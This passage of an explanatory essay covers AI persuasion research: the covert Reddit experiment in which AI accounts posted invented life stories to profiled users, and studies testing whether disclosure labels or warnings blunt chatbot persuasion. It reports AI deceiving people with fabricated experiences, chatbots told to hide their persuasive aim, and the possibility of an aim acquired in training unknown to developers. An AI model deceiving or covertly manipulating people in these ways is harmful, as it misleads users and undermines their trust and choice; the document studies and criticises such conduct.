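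The forum's users had not agreed to take part. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators made it public on April 26, 2025. The protests therefore came too late to stop it, though people often describe it as halted. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team's preprint was withdrawn.

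A covert design has a scientific advantage because people behave differently when they know they are being studied. But that advantage depends on denying them the choice to refuse. The users had asked for arguments from other people, and many got made-up life stories from a program that had profiled them. The harm also went beyond the people who received a reply, because a forum where strangers discuss their own experiences depends on those experiences being real.

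The experiment adds little to an estimate of how far AI text can persuade people. Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the AI accounts reportedly earned 6 to 12 each. These totals don't show how many users would have changed their minds without the AI, and people who invite arguments against their own opinion are probably easier to persuade than most. The released comments also aren't labeled by which of the three methods produced them, so nobody can use them to compare tailored replies with generic ones.

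The comments do show how AI argued when its instructions put persuasion above ethics. About three-quarters of them appealed to outside sources, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which an AI doesn't have. The AI cited authorities more and disagreed more openly than human commenters on the forum. Jaidka and Ahmed can't tell which of these habits, if any, changed people's minds.

### Readers who know the AI is trying to persuade them

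Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether such a notice makes people harder to persuade. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and some saw the label with the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions, which included an order to hide that aim.

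| What participants saw | Change in opinion | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points | 0.031 bits |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points | 0.034 bits |
| Label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points | 0.008 bits |

The last column treats the whole change in opinion as an effect of the conversation, although the experiment had no control group that went without a conversation. The comparison between notices doesn't depend on that assumption, because the experiment assigned notices at random. Revealing the aim and instructions halved the change in opinion, which cut the bits by about three-quarters.

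The label failed even though nearly 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. It added no information, since 98% to 99% of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. Labels don't seem to weaken fixed messages either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages moved opinion by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

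Learning the chatbot's goal made people argue back more, rate the conversation as more manipulative, and support stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no notice. But everyone had to complete at least two rounds, so the experiment can't show how many people would have refused to start. If the notice also halved the number of people willing to talk, the average effect would fall to a quarter and, if nobody recorded who took part, the bits would fall to a sixteenth.

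A warning can work even if people don't see the AI's instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 American participants a short, general warning before a political conversation. It said that developers and users can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%). That leaves about 27% of the bits (16% to 40%).

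In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would take. This more specific warning worked no better than the general one, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 48%. The AI usually argued against people's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Part of the measured change was probably this drift, which a warning can't remove. If drift made up 2 of the average 8.4 points, for example, the warning would have cut actual persuasion by 63%.

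A warning that made people distrust everything an AI writes would keep them from benefiting from its accurate answers. Orchinik and Rand found that the warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI (an estimated drop of 0.8 points out of 100). But they didn't test whether warned participants became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, or whether the warning also weakened useful persuasion, such as correcting a false belief.

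These experiments show that text's capacity to steer people is specific to the channel and conditions tested, and that a one-paragraph warning is enough to change it. The warning's protection may not last, because people could get used to a notice that appears before every conversation, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out. Their chatbot also wasn't told which notice a participant had seen, so it kept hiding an aim that some people had just read about. An AI that was told about the notice could admit its aim and explain why its arguments deserved a hearing anyway.

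A notice about the AI's aim is also useful only if it is true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could lie about its instructions. An audit of the instructions would not reveal an aim the AI had acquired in training without its developer's knowledge. A general warning would cover that case, since it doesn't depend on anyone knowing the AI's aim.
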